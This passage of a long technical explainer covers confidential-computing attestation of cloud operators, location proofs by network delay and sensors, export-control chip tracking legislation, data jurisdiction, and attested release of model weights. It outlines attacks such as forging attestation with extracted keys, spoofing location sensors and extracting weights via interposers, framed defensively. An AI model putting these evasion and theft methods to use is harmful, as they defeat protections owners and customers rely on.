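On bare servers the same steps add up to about 1.85 seconds, including 0.55 for the hardware TPM and 1.1 for a TDX report on a local machine. The two reports can be produced in parallel, and a client needs them only once per session, so the delay shouldn't bother a law firm waiting for a summary. The harder requirement is that cloud companies have to issue the certificates and give tenants access to the TPM. Flashbots thinks some will hesitate because this adds work and may reveal details of their systems.

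### Why AMD's confidential VMs don't fit yet

SEV-SNP has no runtime registers, so a verifier has nothing to compare with most of the TPM's registers. As a partial substitute, Flashbots suggests putting hashes of later components in the kernel's command line so that the launch measurement covers them. Arm's design for confidential VMs has suitable registers, but no chips that implemented it were on the market when Rezabek and colleagues revised their paper.

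On Azure, the processor's report covers only the paravisor, so it doesn't overlap with the virtual TPM's record of the guest's software. The certificates for Azure's virtual TPM keys lead to a Microsoft root, which provides another form of evidence about the operator. Customers of Cohere's AMD vaults, which run on Azure, could in principle use that certificate chain as Microsoft's statement that the machine is in its cloud.

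### Google's list of its own chips

Google has since introduced a simpler check, described in its *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*. The client takes the PPID, the platform identifier in Intel's certificate, and looks it up in a public registry of Google's TDX hosts. The document's sample record gives a region, us-central1, and the date Google last provisioned the host's attestation certificates.

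Google also writes a hash of the VM's project number, zone and instance number into the quote's MROWNER field. A client can use this hash to tell which customer's VM it has reached, but only once the registry has shown that the host belongs to Google, because someone running a server in a garage could copy the value.

In most cases, this check would stop the forgeries described in the previous section. An operator who extracts a key from a server in a garage gets a certificate with that server's PPID, which is not in Google's registry. The check would not stop forgeries that use a key copied from a server before Google installed it, or after the server left Google's buildings but was still in the registry.

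Flashbots has added the lookup to its verification software, where it takes one web request. Flashbots would prefer a method that any hosting company could adopt, but chose Google's because it is available now.

### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel has designed such a general method. A Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The owner or a company acting for it signs the statement. It uses a different identifier from Google's, the Platform Instance Identity (PIID), which a machine generates when it first boots and replaces after a factory reset. According to Flashbots, it works like this:

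1. The cloud company records the permanent number of each processor as it enters the fleet.
2. The machine generates its PIID, and an Intel-signed manifest links the PIID to the processors inside.
3. The cloud company checks the processors against its inventory and signs an endorsement of the PIID.
4. The verifier compares the PIID in the attestation evidence with the one in the endorsement.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft for the IETF, defines the format. An endorsement contains the PIID, the owner's name (preferably an internet domain) and a validity period. The format allows no other claim about the machine, so the owner can't use it to state which building or country the machine is in.

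The client also has to decide whose signatures to accept. A provider with a server in a garage could sign an endorsement that names Google as the owner. The endorsement would be well formed, so the client would have to reject it on the grounds that Google didn't authorize the signer. The draft leaves each client to obtain a list of trusted signers.

An endorsement can also remain valid after it stops being true. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, and the draft provides no way to revoke a single one, although an operator can revoke the certificate that signed a whole batch. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods and a factory reset when a machine changes hands. A reset gives the machine a new PIID, so old endorsements no longer match. It also helps with keys stolen earlier, because if a cloud company resets a server on arrival and endorses only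 the new PIID, quotes forged under the old one will fail the check.

In their workshop paper on DCEA and POE, researchers at Flashbots describe a dishonest data center operator who takes an endorsed server out of the building without resetting it. The server keeps its PIID and passes every check until the endorsement expires or the cloud company updates its records. The researchers therefore call Proof of Cloud a "point-in-time snapshot", and the description applies to DCEA too.

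POE identifies the owner of the hardware, but the owner could run a modified hypervisor on an endorsed machine. DCEA on a bare server shows which hypervisor is running. POE may be enough when one company owns the hardware and runs the host, and the customer has a contract with that company. A client that distrusts the host's manager also needs something like DCEA.

In the essay, the Ritual employee blames Intel for the slow adoption of POE. Intel plans to eventually include endorsements in the quote itself, so hosting companies have little reason to build a separate system for distributing them. According to Benny_Intel, a forum moderator, in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, the first release of Intel's generator extracted identifiers. The July draft describes open-source programs that also sign and check endorsements. AMD had announced nothing comparable when the essay appeared.

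### The alliance's registry and the server in a garage

POE needs an operator who is willing to sign, whereas the Proof of Cloud alliance sends people to inspect machines. The alliance describes itself as a vendor-neutral group that maintains a signed registry of cloud servers, and lists Secret Network and Phala as members. According to iExec's *Proof of Cloud*, an entry binds a chip's identifier to a specific location in a guarded facility, and several independent members have to approve it.

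zkVerify (2025), another participant, describes an inspection. The participants used prepared scripts, sent random challenges to each machine, verified its TDX quotes on the spot and shared hashes of the results so that others could compare them. They had apparently covered five machines, with a sixth to follow. The Ritual employee doubts that inspecting processors one by one can work on a large scale.

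A client doesn't see the inspection, so it sends the quote to a server. Proof of Cloud's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server* documents the server's software. The server verifies the quote, extracts the PPID or AMD's equivalent, and checks it against lists of approved and revoked machines. If the machine passes, the server returns a signed token with the machine's identifier, a label, the time and the measurements. In one mode, several servers have to sign the token. This method works with SEV-SNP because it doesn't compare registers.

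The token has no separate field for the site, so it shows the client that the alliance approved a machine but not necessarily where that machine was. Revocation may also be slow, because both lists are part of the server's software image and a newly revoked machine keeps passing until somebody rebuilds and restarts the server.

In 2026, a user of dstack, the framework behind Phala's service, complained publicly that the list had included a server kept in a garage. The user cited a Phala video in which the server's owner was surprised to find it on the list. The account is secondhand, but if it is true, quotes forged with that server's key would carry an approved identifier, leaving every client that accepts any machine on the list vulnerable to them.

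The same user correctly objected that a PPID doesn't show where a chip is now. If somebody moves a server to a garage a week after an inspection, its PPID stays the same. However, presenting a genuine machine's PPID from another machine is harder than the user suggested. Intel signs the certificate that contains the PPID, so an impostor also needs the genuine machine's keys. Only someone who has had access to the listed machine could extract them.

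Another public complaint is about conflicts of interest, because some members sell services that run on the listed machines and so gain from lenient listing standards. Requiring several members to sign reduces this problem only if they don't all share that interest.

The alliance's plans address some of these objections. According to the Ritual employee's essay, human inspection is the first of three levels. The second would add DCEA's comparison of TEE and TPM evidence, and the third would add continuous monitoring of the machines. Only the first was in operation when the essay appeared, and the public still couldn't search the registry. Separately, Phala now documents a version of dstack for Google Cloud that collects both TDX and TPM evidence.

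A more basic objection, from a reader of the essay, is that if TEEs fail against anyone who can touch the hardware, and the remedy is to accept only machines in large data centers, the user might as well trust Google, Microsoft or Amazon. The author replied that TEEs and guarded buildings protect against different attacks. That doesn't help if the law firm fears the cloud company itself, because a company's own signature can't show that it is honest. The author conceded that legal orders remain a problem.

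### Operator, building and country

| Method | Operator | Building | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The cloud company that certified the TPM's key | Not identified, though the company implies that it is one of its own | Only if the certificate includes a region |
| Google's host registry | Google | Not identified | Google's record of the region |
| POE | The named owner, if the client trusts the signer | Nothing | Nothing |
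| The alliance's registry | At most what the machine's label shows | The inspected site, if the client can see the record | Follows from the site, as of the inspection |

The operator column has the best evidence, because a company that signs for its machines can know which ones it owns. The country column depends on manually entered records. A cloud company has little reason to falsify them for one tenant, so Google's registry is better evidence than the inference provider's word. If the firm's provider used TDX machines in Google's Frankfurt region, the firm could look up the host and find that region listed. But the firm could not detect an error in Google's inventory or a server that had moved since the last update.

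Rezabek and colleagues note that a virtual TPM's certificates often include the cloud region and zone, which they treat as a privacy problem for the cloud customer. They suggest comparing the two reports inside the confidential VM and releasing only a yes or no. Their alternative is a zero-knowledge proof that would show that the certificate comes from an approved cloud company without revealing which one. Either would suit an inference provider that wants to keep its suppliers secret, but the law firm could no longer tell whether its contract stayed in the EU.

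## Proving the country: location tags, network delay and chip location checks

The law firm in Hamburg would get a region that Google itself recorded in a registry of its own hosts, which is more than most buyers of AI services get.

### What buyers are sold

Large model providers sell a choice of region, which they call data residency. A provider may promise to store prompts and answers in a region, to run the model there, or both. A contract that covers only storage leaves the provider free to process the firm's document anywhere.

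OpenAI introduced European data residency in February 2025. API customers could choose Europe for a new project, and OpenAI promised to handle those requests in the region without retaining them. For the business and university versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI at that time promised only to store data in the region.

Anthropic added a setting called `inference_geo` to its API in February 2026. Customers could choose "us", which cost 10% more, or "global", the default. The setting had no European value at first, so the law firm would have had to buy Anthropic's models through a cloud company with European regions. Google's Vertex AI platform has regional endpoints and a global one. According to Google's documentation, users of the global endpoint can't control or know which region processes a request.

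Customers have little evidence for these promises beyond a contract and perhaps an auditor's report. Anthropic's API also returns a field that names the geography where the model ran, which helps customers catch their own configuration mistakes. But Anthropic's server writes that field and no hardware signature covers it, so it doesn't help a customer who doubts Anthropic.

### Location tags

In *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (2015), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology described a prototype that put a location under a hardware signature. It used servers with Intel processors and TPMs:

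1. When a server is installed, an administrator creates a tag that describes its location and stores the tag's hash t in the TPM's permanent memory.
2. Each time the server starts, it extends t into one of the TPM's boot registers: R ← H(R ‖ t).
3. The TPM signs the register, and the cloud's management software compares the value with a list of approved tags.
4. The management software starts a customer's workload only on a server with an approved tag, and won't move it to a server without one.

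The signature proves that this TPM holds this tag, but the tag's accuracy depends on the person who entered it. If an administrator puts the Frankfurt tag into a server bound for Shanghai, every later check passes. The checks also pass if somebody moves the server after installation.

Tags are still useful against accidents. A cloud short of capacity may move work to any free machine, and the prototype would stop it from moving a German customer's work abroad. The customer can trust the operator for this purpose, because the operator wants to avoid the mistake.

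### Network delay

A quick reply limits how far away the machine that sent it can be, as in the response-time test described earlier, and the limit doesn't depend on anyone's records. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the machine a fresh random number and starts a clock. The machine returns a reply that only the holder of its secret key could compute. If the round trip takes T milliseconds, of which the machine needs p to compute the reply, the distance d in kilometers is at most

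d ≤ 200 × (T − p) / 2

The 200 is the speed of light in glass fiber, in kilometers per millisecond, and the division by two accounts for the signal going out and back. A round trip of 10 ms, with no allowance for processing, puts the machine within 1,000 km of the landmark.

The verifier should subtract only the minimum time the machine needs for the computation. If the verifier allows 4 ms for a computation that a faster chip finishes in 1 ms, the machine could be 300 km farther away than the formula gives. Subtracting nothing (p = 0) is always safe, but it makes the circle of possible locations larger.

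One landmark is rarely enough to prove a country. Each additional one draws another circle, and the machine must be inside all of them. Suppose the law firm's provider says that its server is in Frankfurt, and the firm wants to know that it is in the EU:

| Landmark | Round trip | Maximum distance | Places outside the EU that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 10 ms | 1,000 km | London, Zurich and others |
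| Berlin | 6 ms | 600 km | Kaliningrad, in Russia |
| Amsterdam | 6 ms | 600 km | London, Basel |

The Berlin and Amsterdam circles overlap only in the EU and at sea, so the two measurements together settle the question, though neither does alone. The firm could also use its own office as a landmark, so it wouldn't have to trust anyone else's clock.

A server can fail this test even when it is where the provider says it is. Cables don't run in straight lines and routers add delay, so a server in Frankfurt may take 10 ms to answer a request from Berlin. The measurement then proves less about the server's location, but it doesn't show that the provider lied.

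The formula also assumes that the signal goes through ordinary fiber. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, which is why some stock traders use microwave links. An attacker with such a link could be 900 km away when the table gives 600 km, which puts Switzerland back in the overlap. A verifier that needs a strict bound has to use the higher speed, although building a microwave link to fake an inference server's location seems far-fetched.

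### Why a relay can't shorten the distance

An operator with a machine in Shanghai might put a relay next to the Frankfurt landmark. The relay can't answer by itself because it doesn't have the secret key. It has to forward the random number to Shanghai, nearly 9,000 km away, and the round trip takes almost 90 ms in fiber. The path through a relay is never shorter than the direct one, so relaying can only make a machine look farther away. This is an advantage over the connection checks described earlier, which a relay can sometimes pass.

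The random number must be unpredictable here too. Otherwise, the Shanghai machine could compute the reply in advance and leave it with the relay.

Attestation reports take too long to produce to serve as the timed reply. In the tests by Rezabek and colleagues, a virtual TPM needed about 300 ms to sign one. If the verifier allows no processing time, the bound is

200 × 300 / 2 = 30,000 km

and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. A better design separates the slow step from the timed one. The machine first uses its attestation report to establish a secret k with the landmark. It then answers each random number n with H(k ‖ n), which takes microseconds. Stefan Brands and David Chaum described the general idea in 1993 under the name distance bounding.

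### The key's location and the model's location

The bound applies to whatever device holds the key, which may not be the machine that ran the model. A provider could keep a genuine machine in Frankfurt only to answer landmarks, and send every prompt to Shanghai. It could also extract a key from a machine, as TEE.fail did, and install a copy in Frankfurt.

The law firm can rule out the idle machine only if the same confidential VM replies to the landmarks and decrypts the contract. The free field of the attestation report could cover both the VM's encryption key pk and the secret used for the timed replies. If the measured software never releases that secret or the private key matching pk, and never forwards prompts, a fast reply limits how far away the VM that decrypts the contract can be, which gives the firm evidence about its own request.

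There is no such remedy for a copied key. A provider that can forge attestation reports can run any program in Frankfurt, including one that replies to the landmarks' delay probes and forwards the prompts elsewhere. So a location proof based on network delay is only as reliable as the hardware's protection of its keys.

### Satellites and phone networks

*Modernizing Workload Security* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a draft for the IETF by engineers from Intel, Telefónica and other companies, proposes attaching location sensors to servers. The aim is to let a workload run or read data only while signed evidence places its host inside a geofence, which is a boundary on a map.

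Each server has a satellite receiver, a mobile network module or both. At startup, the server records hashes of the sensors' firmware and the rest of its boot software in the TPM. A program on the host collects readings and combines them into one location with a quality score, adding Wi-Fi data if necessary. The server signs the result with a key backed by the TPM, and a separate management service checks it against lists of approved TPMs and sensors. The checks repeat while the server runs, so the service detects removed sensors and swapped SIM cards. A sensor plugged into a running server doesn't count until the next restart.

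This is harder to fool than a location tag, because moving the server changes the readings. It is also better than the usual method of looking up an IP address, which fails when a VPN hides the real address, as Krishnan and colleagues point out.

But the TPM signs whatever the sensor reports, and the operator could fool the sensor with fake signals, since real satellite signals are weak and easy to imitate. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data center, so the receiver would need an outside antenna, connected by a cable that the operator could tamper with.

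Carrier data may be better evidence, since the phone company runs the masts and has no obvious reason to lie for an inference provider. To fake a Frankfurt location, the operator would have to place the SIM there and relay its signals to a server elsewhere, which is possible but would add delay. A verifier could therefore combine the sensors with timed replies.

### Location checks for exported chips

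Location checks get most of their funding and political attention because of export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers ship them there through other countries. Regulators want to know whether a chip sold to a company in Malaysia, say, is still in Malaysia.

Researchers favor the network-delay method. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found that this method is harder to spoof than GPS and less precise, but precise enough for export control. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

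*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also prefers timed pings to other ways of locating chips, and to inventory software and inspections by mail or video. It is more cautious about the price, which it calls "feasible but non-trivial", and its scheme includes physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET expects such a system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks people have given too little attention to the shortcomings.

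Network delay can locate a chip only approximately. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a CSET figure of about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so this precision requires a nearby landmark and a very fast reply. It would be enough to tell Frankfurt from Zurich, but not to reliably tell Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian data center hub across the strait, or one data center from its neighbor. The law firm could learn the country this way, but not whether the building has guards.

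NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips in question, announced location software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the US. It covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. NVIDIA gave no starting date or list of chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses data from the servers and communication delays.

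NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify their chips' locations for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces US export controls. A company suspected of violating those controls would therefore receive the evidence before the bureau does. CSET recommends that an independent company certified by the bureau run the landmarks and the servers that receive the reports, and that a single body keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales.

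NVIDIA's announcement doesn't mention giving the results to people who send prompts. Even if they received them, the results would show only where the provider's GPUs are. The check can't show who is using a chip, as Voltgrid News notes, so a user in China can rent a GPU in Malaysia without being detected. A provider could also pass the check with GPUs in Frankfurt and still forward the firm's contract to another company.

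### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks for advanced chips. A July revision, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would let a company meet the requirement by using timed pings, arranging regular inspections at the approved site, or having a US-headquartered firm that controls the chips certify that none are missing.

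In June 2026, Representative Huizenga of Michigan proposed adding a chip security section to the annual defense bill (Huizenga, 2026). The section would begin with a government assessment of which mechanisms can reliably detect when someone has diverted a chip or illegally accessed it. By mid-July, a House committee had advanced a version of the Act, and the Senate's defense bill was likely to include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Jim Banks's office. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills on December 3.

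On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defense bill text that the two chambers had negotiated. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it that week. The bill would also require a license for remote access to AI chips, which addresses the case of the rented GPU in Malaysia that a location check misses.

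### Feasibility, spoofing, privacy and kill switches

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking can't work at scale because chips sit inside devices inside servers, often several companies removed from the original buyer.

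NVIDIA's engineers seem to have been less doubtful. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarizes an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, who recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm his account. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports that developers have demonstrated timed pings on NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA's decision in November to require its own tool makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, at least with customers who cooperate.

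Location checks are harder to rely on when customers don't cooperate. Voltgrid News cites a Tech Times report that a smuggler with enough money and skill might be able to fake an approved location. The same report says that, according to NVIDIA, the attestation behind Fleet Intelligence works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 is excluded even though it has an attestation key, so the obstacle may be missing software support. A smuggler could extract a chip's key and keep it at the approved site or, more simply, disconnect the chip from the internet. The lack of a response wouldn't show where the chip went, but it would give inspectors a reason to visit.

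Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that timed pings don't reveal exact locations or expose the data that a chip processes. This privacy claim is convincing for the ping, which carries a random number and a reply, but less so for a tool like Fleet Intelligence that collects other data from the servers. NVIDIA hasn't said whether the government will see any of that data outside audits.

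The most prominent objection is that a chip that reports its location might also obey an order to shut down. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had called NVIDIA to a meeting over alleged tracking and remote shutdown capabilities in its H20 chips. NVIDIA denies that its chips have backdoors or kill switches, and repeated the denial when it launched its location software (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*).

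Supporters of the Act reply that it rules such features out. *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes provides only that nobody may read the law as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so the law may still permit one. The supporters are right, though, that location checks and kill switches are technically separate. A chip can answer a ping without accepting commands from the landmark, and independent review of the firmware could confirm that it accepts none.

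### Whose courts can demand the data

Even if all of this worked and the law firm had proof that a confidential VM in Frankfurt processed its contract, a foreign court might still be able to demand a copy.

On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France. Senators asked whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never hand French citizens' data to the US authorities without the French government's consent. He said he couldn't, but that it had never happened. Microsoft already had an arrangement for keeping European customers' data in Europe, so the location of the servers was not in dispute.

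His answer follows from the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are in the United States or abroad. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's challenge to a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin. The new law settled the question and ended the case. A provider can ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only in limited circumstances.

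Buying from a European company doesn't always protect data from foreign court orders. In September 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order requiring OVHcloud, a French company with a Canadian subsidiary, to give Canadian police customer data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. French law forbids handing over such data outside the official channels between governments, so OVHcloud faced penalties in one country or the other. It asked a higher court to review the order.

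European buyers have started to treat jurisdiction as a requirement separate from location. In October 2025 the European Commission published a framework for scoring cloud services on sovereignty, based partly on a supplier's exposure to foreign law as well as where it processes data. Proof of location would still help the law firm comply with EU rules on sending personal data abroad, because those rules depend partly on where the data go.

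For protection against a court order, whether the provider can read the data matters more than location. With an encrypted service like Cohere's, a provider in any country has only ciphertext to hand over, unless a court orders it to change the software or tamper with its own hardware.

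## Models on the customer's own premises: attested release of model weights

The law firm in Hamburg could run the model in its own server room. It would then know where the machine is and who operates it, and no outside company would need a copy of the contract. Haslam (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, reports that air-gapped servers, which have no connection to an outside network, have become vital to some large users of AI.

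If the model is proprietary, its owner now has the problem the firm used to have, because the weights are on hardware that someone else controls. They may have cost millions of dollars to train, and a customer who copied them could run the model without paying. The owner therefore wants evidence about the customer's machine before releasing the weights in usable form.

### Three arrangements

When a model's weights are open, its owner has no secret to protect. The firm downloads a model such as GPT-OSS or Qwen, and what leaves its premises depends on how it sets up its own server. Сизов (2026) notes in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* that companies increasingly use open models, which they can run without having to trust an AI lab.

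The firm still has to trust the files it downloads. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) distinguishes attestation, which covers the running machine, from provenance, which covers the origin of the files. Both matter because even an uncompromised machine can load poisoned weights. So far, poisoned weights seem to be the smaller danger. The security executive Jaushin Lee tells Zorz in *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (2026) that manipulated weights appear mostly in research and conference demonstrations, while most real incidents involve developers' tools and open-source packages.

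Proprietary models have also become available on site. In December 2026, Amazon's cloud company, AWS, began offering Anthropic's Claude models inside customers' data centers through AWS AI Factories. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), the customer provides space and power, AWS installs and operates the machines, and all prompts and answers stay on those machines during inference. Amazon also says that model providers have no access to customers' content and that nobody trains models on it. OpenAI's models are also becoming available this way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

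The customer does not control these machines, even though they are on its premises. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, points out that customers still depend on AWS and Anthropic, and AWS remains subject to US court orders. AWS (2025) describes the factories as separate environments that also integrate with its other services, so a customer has to check which of those services run elsewhere. For example, KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* notes that a service for Claude agents, which AWS announced on the same day, runs in AWS's cloud, where the agents' memory and session history are stored.

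Microsoft (2026) offers large models for sites without a network connection, using a product called Foundry Local. Help Net Security's *Microsoft expands Sovereign Cloud security with governance, local productivity and AI* reports that the models run on the customer's hardware and that data, identities and operations stay in the customer's private cloud. Microsoft still helps with deployment and updates, so new software has to reach these sites offline, perhaps on a drive that a technician carries.

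| Arrangement | Example | Who runs the machine | What the vendor says stays on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Qwen on the firm's own server | The customer | The vendor makes no promise, because it plays no part |
| Proprietary model, connected | Claude in an AWS AI Factory | AWS | Prompts and answers during inference |
| Large model, no connection | Foundry Local | The customer, with Microsoft's support | Data, identities and operations |

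### Unlocking the weights

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how a model's owner can send its weights to a machine the owner doesn't control. The design uses attested key release, in which a key service gives a decryption key only to a machine whose attestation report meets a policy.

The owner encrypts the weights W with a data key k and sends the encrypted file to the customer, who can store it anywhere. The owner then encrypts k with a master key K, which only the key service holds:

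weights file = E(k, W)

wrapped key = E(K, k)

The key service therefore handles only a few bytes, while the hundreds of gigabytes of weights can travel separately. The steps below combine this design with the single-use challenge in a newer standard, the Weight Custody Manifest:

1. A confidential VM boots on the customer's server, and the processor measures its software.
2. The VM asks the key service for its challenge, a nonce c.
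3. The VM creates a fresh key pair with public key pk and requests an attestation report that covers pk and c. If the model runs on a GPU, the GPU supplies its own report.
4. The VM sends the reports and the wrapped key to the key service.
5. The key service checks the certificates, revocation lists, firmware level and debug flag, and compares the measurements with the owner's policy.
6. If everything matches, the service recovers k and returns Enc(pk, k).
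7. The VM decrypts k, uses it to decrypt the weights in protected memory, and loads them onto the GPU.

The customer's staff can record all of this traffic and learn nothing from it, because the private key that matches pk stays inside the VM. When the VM restarts, it loses both that private key and k, so it has to repeat the process. The owner can then refuse, for instance if the contract has ended or someone has found a flaw in the approved software.

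A machine that never restarted could keep the weights indefinitely. Microsoft therefore recommends treating each release as a renewable lease, which ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. The software in the VM would have to enforce the lease by erasing k and the weights when it ends.

The policy must also identify the exact program. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that launch measurements may not be enough, because many servers start a basic system first and load other programs later, in containers. Two different containers on the same system then produce the same launch measurements, so a customer could write a container that copies the weights and still get the key. Confidential AI, which sells software for such systems, ties the key to one container image and its startup settings.

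The owner and the customer both need to know what the approved program does. A confidential VM that hides the weights from the customer also hides what the program does with the customer's prompts. If either side builds the program alone, the other can't rule out a hidden function. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that both sides inspect the source code and use a reproducible build to check that the program matches it. The program should be a general loader that contains no secrets, because the customer can reverse-engineer its image. One loader can serve many models, so they don't need to review a new program for each model.

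### Who holds the master key

Anyone who controls the key service and has the encrypted file can read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it:

| Place | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company's key service, in the model owner's account | Some already support attestation | The cloud company, or a thief who takes over the account, can change the policy and decrypt the weights |
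| The model owner's own machine | The cloud company can't change the policy | The owner has to build a secure service and connect it to the customer's site |
| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the TEE | Hard to build, because some TEEs can't store a key through a restart |

They note that RAND's security levels for model weights effectively require the key to stay inside the TEE when the likely thieves include well-resourced states.

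The owner also has to keep the policy up to date. If the policy still allows an old version of the loader that has a security hole, a customer can run that version, obtain the key and use the hole to copy the weights.

Ready-made products are starting to appear. Spectro Cloud describes one in which the security company Fortanix checks attestation and releases keys, while Spectro Cloud keeps the GPU servers in the state that attestation depends on. Without that maintenance, a routine firmware update could change the measurements and lock out a paying customer.

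The Weight Custody Manifest comes from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique as saying that the standard "protects the model from the customer". The standard is a developer preview. Its public test suite has 91 checks, but they use invented certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, including AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Those runs are better evidence that the protocol works, but the model's owner needs protection more on a customer's premises than in a guarded cloud building.

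### Without a connection

At a disconnected site, the key service can't check certificates with the chip makers, and the owner can't change the policy remotely. Microsoft says such sites can't rely on live policy updates or revocation and must verify and enforce the rules locally.

| What the check needs | Connected site | Disconnected site |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' certificates | The key service downloads them | Someone stores copies at installation and replaces them after firmware updates |
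| Revocation lists | Current | As old as the last delivery |
| List of approved software | The owner can change it at once | The owner's changes wait for the next delivery |
| Master key | With the owner | In a device at the site |
| Log of key releases | The owner can watch it | The owner reads it at the next visit |

Suppose that a technician brings new lists every D days and that each lease lasts L days. If the owner withdraws approval just after a visit, and the machine renews its lease just before the next one, it can keep running for

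D + L

more days. With visits every 30 days and leases of 7 days, that is 37 days.

The customer could also refuse to load the new list. To prevent this, the local key service can stop renewing leases when its list is too old, but then a hospital might lose access to its model because a technician was late with the new list. The service also needs a clock the customer can't turn back and a counter that prevents anyone from restoring an older list.

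The hardest part is deciding where to keep K. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone but the model owner controls the key service, and only software policies protect it, that party can decrypt the weights. Their paper doesn't discuss disconnected sites, but the warning applies directly to them. At such a site, the owner would have to put K inside a TEE or a hardware security module (HSM), a device that holds keys and may erase them if someone opens it. An HSM may resist tampering better than a server processor, but it eventually has to give k to that processor. It protects the master key but does little for the weights once the VM has decrypted them.

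For especially risky models, the two companies suggest keeping the key service disconnected until someone needs it. At an air-gapped site, the owner's technician could bring the key service, start the model and take the service away. Every restart, including one after a power cut, would then require a visit.

### The customer can open the case

Attested key release is weakest against the customer, who has physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD exclude physical tampering from the attacks their TEEs are meant to withstand. A customer who extracts an attestation key with an interposer can forge a report containing a pk whose private key the customer holds. The key service would then encrypt k to that pk, and the customer could decrypt the whole weights file on an ordinary computer.

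A thief needs to decrypt the weights only once, whereas stealing a firm's prompts requires continued access. Revoking the machine's certificate afterwards does not undo the theft. A customer can also keep the encrypted file and wait for someone to find a flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one key for too many copies, so that a leak at one site does not expose the rest.

RAND's two highest security levels call for TEEs with protection against physical attacks, so by that standard the most dangerous models shouldn't be on an Intel or AMD server that the customer runs.

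AWS AI Factories reduce the risk by leaving AWS in charge of the machines. They use Nitro v7, AWS hardware that isolates customers' workloads, and Сизов reports that Amazon calls it one reason Anthropic allowed Claude on customers' premises. Amazon says Nitro v7 provides "Zero Operator Access" to the AI chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that such restrictions are difficult for outsiders to verify, and the independent review of Nitro they cite dates from 2023, before this version. Amazon's claim also concerns the operator's access, so the feature doesn't by itself stop a customer's employee from opening a server.

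Microsoft says that physical controls have to address what measurement can't see. Three kinds of control are available, and each has a gap.

A contract can forbid the customer from opening the servers, set damages and give the model's owner a right to inspect. That should deter a bank, which has money to lose and a regulator to answer to. It offers less protection against a dishonest technician, and even less against a government. Amazon names government agencies among the intended customers. A contract also helps only if the owner learns of the theft, and stolen weights can run unnoticed inside the organization that took them.

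Measures such as numbered seals, cameras and switches on the case make tampering more likely to be discovered. A seal doesn't stop someone from opening the case, but it can show that they did, even after they have removed the interposer.

Without seals, inspections achieve little. If an interposer is in place for a time t and inspectors come at one random moment in each period T, the chance that they find it is

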